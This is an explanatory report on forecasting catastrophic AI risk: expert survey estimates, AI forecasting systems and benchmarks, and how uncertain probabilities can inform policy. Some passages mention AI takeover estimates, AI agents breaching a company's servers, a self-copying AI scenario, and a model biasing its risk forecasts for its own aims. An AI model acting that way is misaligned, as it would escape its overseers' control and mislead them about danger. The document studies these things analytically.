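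| Saeri and colleagues | Late 2025 | Experts on the risk, mean | Dangerous AI capabilities cause over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or comparable harm | 2030 | 21.5% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | October 2024 | Nuclear experts, median | Nuclear weapons kill over 10 million people | 2045 | 5% |
| Axios | September 2025 | Dario Amodei | Things go "really, really badly" | None given | 25% |
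| Harford | September 2026 | Evan Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Ten years | Over 10% |
| EconoTimes | November 2026 | Paul Christiano | AI takeover | One year | 10% |
| EconoTimes | November 2026 | Paul Christiano | AI takeover, if companies take no proactive steps | Three years | Near 50% |

### How much comes from the threshold?

The Delphi study's 21.5% is about seventy times the 0.3% that LEAP's experts gave for roughly the same period. The difference in harm thresholds can explain much of this gap. LEAP's experts gave a 62% chance that the smaller harm event will happen by 2050 and, if it happens, a one in four chance that it will happen by 2031. Together, these answers imply a chance of about 16% by 2031, which is about fifty times the estimate the same panel gave for the larger event in the same survey.

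The two lower thresholds require different numbers of deaths, 50 for LEAP and a million for the Delphi study, but $100 billion in losses is enough to meet either. The AIRO dashboard treats 100,000 deaths as equivalent to $220 billion in damage. At that rate, $100 billion is equivalent to about 45,000 deaths, so the Delphi study's threshold is much easier to reach through financial losses than through deaths. Saeri and colleagues admit that the thresholds for different kinds of harm may not match, and that experts may have focused on whichever kind was easiest to quantify.

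The threshold probably explains most but not all of the gap. LEAP's 16% covers every kind of AI accident or attack, whereas the 21.5% covers just one of 24 risk areas. Intangible harms, such as authoritarian rule, may explain some of the rest, because LEAP's event leaves them out.

The way Saeri and colleagues asked for and averaged the estimates may also have raised them. Someone with no idea what to expect might divide 100% evenly among the five levels of harm, which would put 20% on catastrophe. The experts didn't all do this, since their average severity for the worst risks was 3.49 out of 5, and an even split would give 3. But a scale with only five levels makes it easier to put 10% or 20% on the top level than 0.3%. The study also reports means, which a few very high answers can pull up, while LEAP reports medians. Specialists may also rate their own subject as more dangerous than outsiders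 would. When all the participants chose their three greatest concerns from the whole list, overreliance on AI ranked eighth, although it ranked only twentieth on the specialists' severity scores.

### Deadlines and assumptions

Estimates also depend heavily on the deadline. LEAP's experts put the risk by 2100 at about seventeen times the risk by 2030. An undated figure like Amodei's could therefore be alarming or fairly ordinary, depending on whether he meant the next five years or the next hundred.

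Many of the highest figures also depend on an assumption about what people will do. Christiano's 50% applies if companies fail to take proactive steps, and the Delphi study's 21.5% applies if nobody adds safeguards. LEAP's main estimates account for the precautions its experts expect, and those experts gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union will restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. A conditional warning can be sound even if the disaster is unlikely, because the warning may prompt people to act.

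Different expectations about the speed of AI progress explain some of the remaining disagreement. LEAP's overall estimate of 2% by 2050 combines slow, moderate and rapid futures, so someone who was sure of rapid progress but otherwise agreed with the median expert would say 5%. That difference matters to anyone who agrees with Todd that most forecasters have underestimated AI, but 5% is still far below the figures that Christiano and Hubinger gave.

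### Who was asked, and what they really disagree about

A panel's estimates also depend on how its members were selected. In the XPT, where many experts had ties to a movement concerned about AI, experts put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 20%. LEAP's more varied experts put it at 10%, close to the XPT superforecasters' 9%. Forecasters with good records also disagree with each other. Samotsvety, a group of successful tournament forecasters, put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, assuming no other catastrophe came first. The XPT's superforecasters put the chance of AI causing a global catastrophe by 2100 at 2.13%. Part of that difference must come from the groups forecasting different events, since a takeover might leave most people alive.

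These differences don't explain all of the disagreement, because people who answer the same question about the same period still disagree. In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, Rosenberg and colleagues also asked for the chance that more than 60% of humanity would die within a five-year period before 2100. The median was 32% in the concerned group and 1% among the skeptics. This ratio of 32 is much smaller than the ratio of more than 160 for existential catastrophe, so the choice of event affected even this carefully designed comparison, but it is still far too large to be explained by wording.

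Christiano's estimate is also high even if only one takeover in ten would kill more than a tenth of humanity. His 10% would then imply a 1% chance of a global catastrophe within a year, the same chance the median LEAP expert gave for the whole period to the end of 2030 in the rapid scenario. His own figure for such a catastrophe is presumably higher, since he thinks many deaths are reasonably likely in a takeover. Some LEAP experts might give higher numbers today, because their survey closed before AI agents broke into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face in July.

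The rapid scenario assumes AI that equals or surpasses the best humans by 2030, so the speed of progress can't be the main reason Christiano's estimate differs from the median expert's. They seem to disagree about whether such systems would turn against people and whether anyone could stop them in time.

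## Can AI systems forecast catastrophic risks?

Since September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute has been asking both people and AI models how likely a catastrophe is. How useful the models' answers are depends on how well AI systems forecast ordinary events and whether that skill carries over to events that have never happened.

An AI forecaster is usually a language model, or several, inside a larger program. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes the system built by Cassi AI, one of the most accurate. It works in four steps:

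1. It breaks the question into smaller ones and writes search queries for them.
2. It collects recent information and discards whatever is irrelevant or out of date.
3. Several models each produce a forecast.
4. Another model studies their reasoning and gives the final probability.

Searching matters because a model's training data stops at some date, and the news that decides a question usually comes later. AI systems can also search very thoroughly. De Neufville (2026), who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that the company's system read Amharic election results in official Ethiopian documents for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another about the Pope's travels.

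### Parity on ForecastBench

Each round of ForecastBench has 500 questions. Half concern data series, such as share prices and interest rates, and half come from forecasting sites such as Polymarket and Metaculus. The human benchmark is still the median forecast of 39 superforecasters who answered one round in July 2024, so comparisons with AI systems in later rounds depend on the institute's adjustment for question difficulty.

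In July 2026 the institute announced that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. For Cassi the p-value was 0.41, so luck would often produce such a gap between two equally accurate forecasters. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind it was between 0.14 and 0.16. Failing to find a significant difference doesn't show that the systems are as good as the superforecasters. Cassi also became the first named system to rank above the superforecasters on questions from forecasting sites. The institute considers these questions a better test of judgment because many concern one-off events.

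Good Judgment Inc.'s *Not So Fast* points out that some of these questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, depend mostly on looking up data. It also objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. The company has a commercial interest in this argument, but it is a good one. In the Good Judgment Project's experiments, teams were more accurate than individuals, and forecasters who updated often tended to be more accurate, so the benchmark probably understates what superforecasters can do. The institute planned a new superforecaster round for the autumn of 2026.

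Superforecasters had raised similar doubts before the result. In a LEAP survey published in February 2026, their median forecast was that AI would beat the benchmark by 2028, while experts said 2030. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a respondent who noted that if enough AI systems took the test, one would eventually pass by chance.

### Are the systems copying the market?

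On questions from forecasting sites, ForecastBench gives participants the site's own probability from ten days before forecasts are due, so a system could do well by repeating it. The institute found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the probabilities it was shown.

Always answering 50% scores 50% on the Brier Index. Dominus calculated that a forecaster who submitted the displayed price unchanged would have scored 70.9% in August 2026. ForecastBench's own baseline models, which lack the tools that competing systems use, scored 51.5% without the price and 68.1% with it, so they would have scored higher by copying it exactly. The superforecasters, who also saw the price, scored 75.6%, and Cassi scored about a point more.

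Cassi's forecasts seem to add some information beyond the market price, though the evidence is weak. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better after Dominus corrected for the number of tests. Cassi and the superforecasters came closest, and each result would have been significant if tested alone.

An AI system that forecasts elections by making small improvements to a good market price may do much worse on catastrophic risks, where there is no well-informed price to start from and it has to produce the whole estimate itself.

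The *Financial Times* compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on US interest-rate decisions since November 2024. Good Judgment reports that the AI only matched the market, and that its explanations showed it relied heavily on market prices. Superforecasters did better. Before the September 2025 meeting, they gave a rate cut a 100% chance, while the market's estimate was in the low 90s. The cut happened, but going from 92% to 100% improves a Brier score by only 0.006, so it would take many such meetings to establish an advantage.

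The *Financial Times* test used past decisions, which can make an AI system look more accurate than it is. The answer may be in the model's training data, or its searches may turn up articles written after the event, even with a date filter. The newspaper restricted the information available to the model to prevent this. ForecastBench and Metaculus avoid the problem by using questions about events that have not happened yet.

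### Live contests against professionals

Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters, chosen for their records on the site, with a team of the ten best AI bots. In the spring 2026 contest, both teams answered 99 questions on subjects from elections to car deliveries. The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it. The bots forecast in the last 90 minutes without access to the professionals' answers. To avoid rewarding luck, Metaculus chose the ten bots by their scores on other questions.

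The bots' score works like Metaculus's Peer score but compares only the two teams. Zero is a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better. The table gives the average scores from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. Its last column shows the probability a bot team would have given the actual outcome if it had earned that score on a question where the professionals gave that outcome 70%.

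| Contest | Bots' average score | Equivalent to |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | 63% |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | 64% |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | 59% |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | 57% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 69.1% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 69.8% |

The summer gap between the professionals and the bots is tiny and not statistically significant (p = 0.935). The change since spring could also easily be due to chance, but the improvement since 2025 is large. The best individual professionals still have an edge, since four of the ten finished the summer ahead of every bot.

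The Metaculus Cup, a separate contest open to both people and AI systems, has about fifty questions a season. According to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Preseen's system came third in the spring, behind two people. On 20 August, AI systems held five of the top ten places in the summer Cup, including first. Luck can greatly affect rankings based on fifty questions, and de Neufville compares these results to exhibition matches. Still, together with the results from ForecastBench and the team contests, they make it reasonable to treat the best AI systems as about as accurate as very good human forecasters on questions that resolve within months.

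### The Automated AI Risk Outlook

The Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO) on 11 September 2026. It uses the four eligible models with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many public AI tests, and includes at most one model from each family. At launch, the four were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.

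The models forecast every week. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that each model chooses its own web searches, reads the results, and submits probabilities with a short rationale and its main sources. The published figure is the unweighted median, which for four forecasts is the average of the middle two.

The first published forecasts date from 10 September.

| Deadline | Catastrophe caused by AI | Catastrophe from any cause |
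|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.01% | 0.04% |
| 2030 | 0.47% | 1.1% |
| 2050 | 6% | 8.5% |
| 2100 | 12.3% | 19% |

The AI models gave higher probabilities of an AI catastrophe than LEAP's experts, who gave 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. The models' figures imply an annual risk that rises from about 0.14% between late 2027 and the end of 2030 to about 0.29% over the next two decades, then returns to about 0.14%. The experts' medians implied a nearly constant risk.

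For 2050, the four models' estimates ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). The middle two averaged 6%, and since neither can exceed 7.5%, both must be at least 4.5%. Three models therefore roughly agreed, but Opus 5's estimate was a quarter of the published figure of 6%.

The institute also examines how the risk depends on AI progress. Each model first predicts the highest score any AI will have on the capabilities index in six months. The median forecast for 10 March 2027 was 176. Each model then forecasts the risk assuming faster progress, with a score that it gave only a one in four chance of being exceeded. The institute reports that this assumption raised the models' forecast of an AI catastrophe by 2030 by a factor of 1.42. That would raise the published figure of 0.47% to about 0.67%.

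Besides catastrophes, AIRO covers human disempowerment and smaller harms from epidemics, cyberattacks and misaligned AI. Some of these forecasts have deadlines as early as six months away, so they can be scored fairly soon, unlike the forecasts about catastrophe.

### Rare events in simulated worlds

Because real catastrophes are rare, researchers can use computer games to test AI forecasts. They stop a game, give an AI model a written report on it, and ask the model to forecast what will happen next. Then they replay the game from that point 1,000 times with different random events. If a city suffers a plane crash in 15 of the 1,000 replays, the true chance was about 1.5%, and the researchers can compare the model's forecast with that number instead of with a single outcome.

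*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models on 940 questions about events in a version of the city-building game SimCity, each with a true chance of 5% or less. The average true chance was 1.5%, but the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. The more capable models overestimated the chances by less.

Part of this comes from how the researchers chose the questions. Suppose a model's report would look the same whether a city's chance of a crash was 1% or 19%. The sensible forecast is 10% in both cases. The test keeps only the city with the 1% chance, so that forecast looks ten times too high. But this can't be the whole explanation, because eight of the 24 models also did worse than a base rate taken from other cities, and the same selection affects that base rate too.

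If AIRO's models share this fault, their estimates of catastrophe are too high. Dividing 6% by some factor to correct for it would be rash, since a simulated plane crash has little in common with an AI catastrophe. The test also set most models to minimal reasoning and did not let them search, so it measures their default behavior rather than what a full forecasting system can do.

AI risk also involves rapid growth that may suddenly stop, and the evidence on how well models forecast such growth conflicts. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) found that more capable models did worse on long-range questions about epidemics, house prices and hyperinflation, because they extended the growth too far. Forecasting Brazil's hyperinflation in the 1980s, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 noted that a currency reform might end it, but still followed the trend to a median forecast about seven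 million times too high. The paper found the same pattern in Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*. When Lee and colleagues later replayed Freeciv games 1,000 times each, more capable models did better, and the models' high-end forecasts were usually too low. The replays are better evidence about Freeciv, but they don't show whether forecasts of AI are more likely to overestimate or underestimate growth.

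### Conditional and causal forecasts

Governments mostly want answers to conditional questions, about what would happen if they acted. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI models on such questions around late 2025 and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The models seemed not to fully understand what a condition was. Researchers he spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought the models were still behind top superforecasters.

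In the Freeciv experiment, each model made a forecast, learned one true fact about what happened later in the game, and forecast again. When the fact should have changed the probability by more than five percentage points, models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. But they misjudged the size of the change so badly that, on average, the new fact did not make their forecasts more accurate. This is a reason to trust the direction of AIRO's 1.42 more than its size.

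Even a perfect conditional forecast may not tell a government what to do. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI systems will soon be visibly dangerous. If they are, governments will pass a safety law with a probability of 80%, and otherwise with a probability of 10%. The law always halves the risk of disaster, from 10% to 5% if the systems are dangerous and from 1% to 0.5% if they aren't. The probabilities of disaster are then:

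- if the law passes: (0.16 × 5% + 0.08 × 0.5%) / 0.24 = 3.5%
- if it doesn't pass: (0.04 × 10% + 0.72 × 1%) / 0.76 = 1.5%

The conditional forecasts are correct, but they make the law look harmful. Governments pass the law mainly when AI is dangerous, so disaster is more likely when it passes. A causal forecast compares the same situation with and without the law.

Asking about each situation separately is one way to get closer to a causal forecast. Ten yes-or-no circumstances produce 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a panel of people but feasible for an AI model. Alexander says at least one company does something like this, but nobody has studied how well it works. The method fails if the list of circumstances leaves out an important one.

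In a simulation, researchers can check causal forecasts by changing one thing and rerunning it. Lee and colleagues gave AI models a report on the first 20 days of an epidemic among 5,000 simulated people and asked how many more would be infected if 25%, 50% or 90% of the population received a vaccine on day 21. All 23 models that answered every question beat a forecast that ignored the vaccine, and more capable models generally did best. But when there was no vaccine, only seven of 24 models beat a standard epidemic formula that used only the numbers in the report. The models' forecasts reflected the fact that vaccines reduce infections, but often gave poor estimates of how many infections there would be. The models were also given the rules of the epidemic, and nobody can supply equivalent rules for AI policy.

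### Shared errors and a possible stake

Taking the median of four models' forecasts helps less than combining four independent forecasts, because the models learned from much of the same text. Suppose the errors of any two models have a correlation of 0.8. The average of all four has an error variance of (1 + 3 × 0.8)/4, or 85% of a single model's, compared with 25% if the errors were independent. Adding more models can make the forecast worse. In Metaculus's summer contest, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, far behind the team of the best ten.

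The models may also make the same errors as people. They were trained on human writing about AI risk, and their searches can turn up LEAP's estimates or Dario Amodei's estimate of 25%. Any agreement between AIRO and LEAP may therefore partly reflect expert opinion in the models' training data and search results. AI forecasters and top human forecasters also gave the same low odds that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2026, so the AI forecasters have no obvious advantage in predicting AI progress.

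The models may also be biased because they are forecasting the behavior of systems like themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic made all four, and training affects how a model talks about AI risk. A company might prefer reassuring answers for commercial reasons, or train a model on the company's own warnings. A model with its own aims might benefit if people underestimated the danger. Nobody appears to have published evidence that any of this affects AIRO's forecasts, and the highest and lowest answers for 2050 came from different companies' models. Scoring would eventually expose a biased forecaster on ordinary questions, but it can't do so for catastrophes. The institute could add models from other developers, or test whether the four also give unusual answers about technologies they have no stake in, though neither check would detect a bias that every model shared.

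### What speed and cost make possible

The strongest argument for AI forecasters is that they can do work that people can't or won't do. De Neufville estimates that a language model can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. Alexander says that hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. AIRO repeats all its questions every week, covering many outcomes, deadlines and levels of severity. Models also don't get tired or drop out, whereas half the experts in the XPT dropped out.

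Using the same method every week makes changes in a model's forecasts easier to interpret, but the forecasts can still be inconsistent with one another. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked models for the probabilities of logically related events in stock-market data and calculated how much a gambler could be sure of winning by betting against them. For example, if a model gave a catastrophe a 3% chance by 2030 but only a 2% chance by 2050, a gambler could sell it a bet that pays $1 if the catastrophe happens by 2030 for three cents, buy the same bet for 2050 for two cents, and gain at least a cent whatever happened. Andrews and Sarkar found substantial inconsistency of this kind, and adding irrelevant details to a question could make it ten times worse.

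Both people and AI models contradict themselves, but this is easier to measure in models because they will answer the same question fifty times, which a panel of experts will rarely do. Researchers could ask models for the risk of extinction as a percentage and as "1 in X", with and without a list of familiar risks for comparison, and check whether the answers differ as much as the public's did in the XPT survey. If they do, the second decimal place in 0.47% means very little.

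## How should uncertain risk estimates be used in decisions?

Governments must decide which AI systems to allow and how much to spend on safety before anyone knows whether the chance of catastrophe is closer to 0.1% or 10%. Some critics think officials should leave such numbers out of these decisions.

### The case against using them

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a skeptic only from past cases, theory or personal judgment, and that all three fail for human extinction caused by AI.

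Because there are no past cases to count, people have compared extinction caused by AI with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows how likely people are to build superintelligence or lose control of it.

Theory can sometimes make up for a lack of observed cases. Scientists have recorded thousands of small asteroid impacts, so they can estimate how often much larger ones happen without having seen any. No comparable theory predicts how technology and governments will develop. Some researchers have estimated the computing power that human-level AI will need by assuming it must match the brain's, but even a correct estimate would not show whether people could control the AI.

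That leaves personal judgment, backed by a forecaster's record on other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such a record carries over to extinction, and argue that it could never reveal that someone exaggerates tiny risks. In their example, one forecaster states the true probability of every event, and another does the same but says 1% whenever the true probability is lower. They calculate that it would take around 100 million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster has the better logarithmic score, and around a trillion for the Brier score.

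Those figures assume that the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, their scores on ordinary events would cancel out, and roughly 100,000 questions would be enough, including about 1,000 on events less than 1% likely. Exaggeration is therefore much easier to detect than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest, except in forecasts of extinction.

They also argue on political grounds that a government owes people reasons when it limits their freedom, for instance by banning the open release of AI models, and that a forecaster's hunch does not count as a reason. They accept forecasts of AI milestones, and think forecasts of extinction may help companies and other private decision-makers. But they think governments should choose policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible, and should not restrict AI development.

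Harford worries instead that even an accurate number may not help. He describes planners at a mainframe computer company who carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but gave little thought to whether people would get it from mainframes or from laptops and game consoles. Similarly, a government that knew the chance of catastrophe was 5% would still not know whether to protect laboratories, power grids or AI companies' servers. Harford also suspects that people often make predictions to start conversations, get attention or improve their reputations, and he doubts that exchanging estimates of doom is a good way to start a serious discussion.

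### What happens without a number

A government's decision about a risk implies a probability even if the government refuses to state one. Suppose a rule would cost $1 billion and would certainly prevent a disaster that would cost $1 trillion. Rejecting the rule as too expensive makes sense only if the disaster is less than 0.1% likely. Officials may reject it without ever having thought about that figure. If they stated it, other people could ask why they believed it.

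One commenter similarly questioned how, if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase it. They answer that the burden of proof falls on people who want to limit freedom. That is a reasonable political principle for acting under uncertainty, but it gives no reason to think the risk is low.

Giving estimates as numbers can also help people notice when they disagree. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor, who tell this story to show that people interpret the same number very differently, would reserve that label for someone whose estimate was about a thousand times lower. If Khan had only said she was an optimist, nobody would have noticed the disagreement.

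### Accuracy and the alarm threshold

Tetlock and colleagues use signal detection theory to separate how well forecasters can recognize real threats from how strong a warning should be before anyone acts on it. In their model, every possible threat gives a forecaster an impression of danger, which varies by chance along a bell curve. Real threats give stronger impressions on average than harmless ones. They put the gap at roughly one standard deviation for superforecasters and half a standard deviation for ordinary forecasters.

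The forecaster raises an alarm whenever the impression is stronger than some threshold. A threshold equal to the average impression from real threats will catch half of them. For a superforecaster, that threshold is one standard deviation above the average impression from harmless cases, so 16% of harmless cases will exceed it by chance. For an ordinary forecaster, 31% will. Lowering the threshold catches more real threats but also causes more false alarms. The table gives the approximate share of harmless cases that would set off an alarm.

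| Real threats caught | False alarms, superforecasters | False alarms, ordinary forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 31% |
| 84% | 50% | 67% |
| 99% | 90% | 96% |

Better forecasters have fewer false alarms in every row of the table, but their skill does not determine which row a government should choose. Suppose officials face 1,000 possible threats, of which ten are real, and superforecasters judge these as well as they did in the tournaments. If officials catch 84% of the real threats instead of 50%, they catch about three more but get about 340 more false alarms, or roughly 100 for each extra threat caught. Going from 84% to 99% adds about 260 false alarms for each extra threat caught. Whether the extra false alarms are worth accepting depends on how much worse it is to miss a threat than to respond to a false alarm. Tetlock and colleagues leave that value judgment to policymakers.

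Policymakers still need a forecast to make that judgment, because the number of false alarms depends on how common real threats are. If 100 of the 1,000 threats were real, catching 84% of them instead of 50% would add only nine false alarms for each extra threat caught.

People who favor precaution would choose a low threshold for acting on risks of irreversible disaster, especially where losses have fat tails. They have good reason to accept many false alarms, because a country can repeal an unnecessary safety rule but humanity can't recover from extinction. But a threshold that catches 99% of real threats also flags 90% of harmless cases, so it barely narrows the list, and officials would still have to judge which threats are likelier.

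The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) endorses the precautionary principle for risks that scientists can't yet assess completely. It concludes that AI companies should extrapolate trends in research and adoption when they look for risks, so precaution in this case leads to more forecasting.

### One decision with three possible risks

A simple way to use a probability is to multiply it by what is at stake. *The Bayesian mindset*, an essay on decision-making, gives the example of travel insurance that costs $10 and has a 1% chance of paying $500. The average payout is $5, so the insurance isn't worth buying.

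Suppose a safety program costs $100 billion and would halve the chance of a disaster that would do $10 trillion in damage. If the chance of disaster is p, the program prevents an average of 0.5 × p × $10 trillion in damage. That equals the program's cost when p is 2%.

| Chance of disaster | Expected damage prevented | Net benefit | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $5 billion | −$95 billion | Reject |
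| 1% | $50 billion | −$50 billion | Reject |
| 10% | $500 billion | $400 billion | Adopt |

Two people who put a risk at 0.1% and 1% disagree tenfold but should make the same choice in this decision. If a government had already ruled out 10%, finding out which of them was right would not help it decide. Research that could distinguish 1% from 10% might be very valuable.

If the government considers all three figures equally likely, it should use their mean, 3.7%, and adopt the program for an expected gain of $85 billion. If it used the median, 1%, it would reject the program. If it could learn the true figure before deciding, it would adopt the program only if the figure were 10%, and its expected gain would rise to $133 billion. The information is therefore worth about $48 billion, provided it arrives in time.

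The probability above which a measure is worthwhile depends on its cost and the size of the loss. A $50 million measure that removed only a hundredth of the risk would be worthwhile at any probability above 0.05%, so all three people should support it. If the disaster would instead kill 800 million people, and the government valued each life at $1 million, the $100 billion program would be worthwhile above 0.025%. All three should then support that program, but they would disagree about an equally effective one that cost $10 trillion, which would be worthwhile only above 2.5%.

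If extinction counts as an infinite loss, any measure that reduces its probability is worthwhile, however unlikely extinction is. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal suffering makes it rational to believe in God. They add that finite losses can create a similar problem, because a 1% chance of billions of deaths could seem to justify stopping AI development on very little evidence.

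The calculation also assumes that the program halves the risk. If it removed only a twentieth, it would be worthwhile only if the risk were above 20%, and all three people should reject it. The program might even increase the risk, for instance by driving research to less careful companies. Officials need to know how a policy would change the risk at least as much as they need to know the overall risk.

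### Limits for AI companies

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) considers how companies could use risk estimates when deciding whether to train or release a model. A risk threshold limits how likely a given harm may be. In Britain's nuclear industry, for example, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. A capability threshold instead depends on what a model can do, such as help a novice make a virus. Capabilities are easier to test than the likelihood of harm.

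Koessler and colleagues recommend using limits on risk together with tests of capabilities. A company would first decide how much risk is acceptable, then estimate which capabilities would push the risk above that level and which safeguards would bring it back down. It would rely mainly on tests of those capabilities. Setting the level first makes it harder for the company to change it once it has a product to sell. But a strict limit would also give the company a reason to produce low estimates, so they want estimates to inform decisions without determining them.

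According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), AI companies mostly use capability thresholds. Many also look at marginal risk, the amount a model adds to some baseline, but they choose different baselines. Judging models by marginal risk can hide growth in the total risk. If ten companies in turn release models that each add 0.1 percentage points to the yearly risk, each company can call its own contribution small even though the total rises by one percentage point.

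CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes the European Commission's code as voluntary. The code calls for companies to estimate the probability and severity of each major risk, though an answer such as "moderate" is enough. Companies must also estimate when their models will reach the next level of risk, and may use pooled forecasts for this. The code requires a safety margin that allows for the past accuracy of similar assessments, so a company whose estimates have often been too low should leave a wider margin.

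Laws can define a harm precisely without saying how likely it must be. According to Jackson and colleagues' summary, California's law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could "plausibly contribute" to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Two companies could estimate the same probability of such harm and still disagree about whether it counts as plausible.

### Risk registers and early warnings

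National risk registers rank threats by likelihood and impact. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) explain in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that Britain's risk assessment leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or less likely than 1 in 100,000 a year. The median LEAP expert's forecast of an AI catastrophe implies an annual probability about 70 times that minimum, but most of the risk lies beyond the two-year limit.

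A country can also rank threats correctly in its risk register and still be unprepared. Pandemic influenza was at the top of Britain's register from 2008 to 2020, but the pandemic that came was COVID-19. People could spread it without symptoms, which the influenza plans had not allowed for.

With early-warning indicators, a government or company decides in advance what it will do if a certain event happens, so it doesn't need to predict when a danger will arrive. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study of biological risk, AI matched top virologists on a test about five years before most participants expected. Safeguards tied to that test would have started on time instead of years too late, as they would have if planned for the expected date. The later trial with novices suggests that the test was a weaker sign of danger than it seemed, so indicators need checking too.

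In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, Abaluck (2026) proposes that regulators pause AI development when the forecast risk of disaster rises above a limit. AI models from several developers would read each company's code, training records and research notes, then forecast the chance of specific disasters over the next one to twelve months if the company continued as planned. One sample question asks whether an AI-assisted biological incident will kill at least a million people by June 2029 if OpenAI releases a future model without stronger safeguards. The pause would last until the forecast risk of resuming had stayed low for a fixed period.

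Abaluck's proposal could stop a company before it built something dangerous, whereas a capability test can only detect what already exists. Abaluck would first compare the AI forecasters with people on events such as model release dates, though success there would be weak evidence of skill at forecasting disasters. Companies might also hide information, which Abaluck would punish with fines, suspended licenses and criminal charges. Abaluck leaves the risk limit open, but writes that a chance of extinction above 10% within a year would require immediate action. Abaluck also suggests that the headline figure might be the highest of the separate risks, which could miss a dangerous total from many smaller risks.

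### Comparing policies and preparing without a forecast

Conditional forecasts let officials compare policies directly. The biological risk study, for example, included forecasts of how much certain safeguards would reduce the danger. Aldred describes an early workshop run by Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, to support US policymakers with such forecasts. The Swift Centre's *Bridging the gap on AI safety policy* reports on a competition to turn forecasts for five AI scenarios into policy advice. The competition's four-page template was meant for officials with 15 minutes to read and 48 hours to make a recommendation. There is little public evidence that such forecasts have changed government decisions, partly because much of the advice is confidential.

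Mengesha and colleagues propose planning for disasters without estimating how likely each one is. They ask what a government would need to be able to do in many different scenarios. If an AI model copied itself to rented computers, for example, someone would have to detect it, and some agency would need the legal power to shut those computers down. The team chose scenarios that differed as much as possible, then rated each capability on whether it would be useful, available in time and irreplaceable.

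In a pilot covering 13 of 65 capabilities, the ability to mobilize institutions and act jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most decision rules. A rule that counted only capabilities able to stop a crisis outright instead favored the power to contain AI systems already in use. At most two people rated each capability, so the results mainly illustrate the method.

This approach suits measures that help in many situations. It still assumes something about probabilities, because counting how many scenarios need a capability gives every scenario equal weight. If half the scenarios were far-fetched, the method could favor preparations that a government would almost certainly never use.

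### How publishing a number can mislead

A single percentage can make a guess look like a measurement. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, gives the example of a die on which you have seen three faces, one with a star and two blank. The three unseen faces could all be blank or all have stars, so the chance of rolling a star could be as low as 17%, which Lohn calls "belief", or as high as 67%, which he calls "plausibility". An estimate of one in three, based only on the faces you have seen, would hide this range.

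Two experts can both say 25% and mean different things. One may be 25% certain that a catastrophe will happen and 75% certain that it won't. The other may be 0.1% certain that it will, 0.3% certain that it won't, and ignorant about the remaining 99.6%. Lohn suggests asking experts for the strength of the evidence on each side as well as a probability. This would help officials decide whether to look for more evidence before acting. It helps less when they must choose immediately, because the second expert's range runs from 0.1% to 99.7% and could justify almost any decision.

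Published estimates can also influence later ones. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that the XPT's medians are now an obvious starting point for anyone rewarded for predicting other forecasters' answers. If future forecasters adjust those medians only slightly, their estimates will move closer together without any new evidence, and officials may mistake the agreement for growing knowledge. Organizers can ask for private estimates before showing earlier ones, but many participants will already have seen the well-known figures.

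A forecast can also change the risk it describes. Suppose the chance of a disaster is 10% if a government does nothing and 5% if it adopts a safety program, and the government will adopt the program only if the published forecast is above 8%. If the forecast is 10%, the government will adopt the program and the chance will fall to 5%, but if the forecast is 5%, the government will do nothing and the chance will stay at 10%. No single forecast can be correct in this case, so forecasters should publish a separate forecast for each choice.

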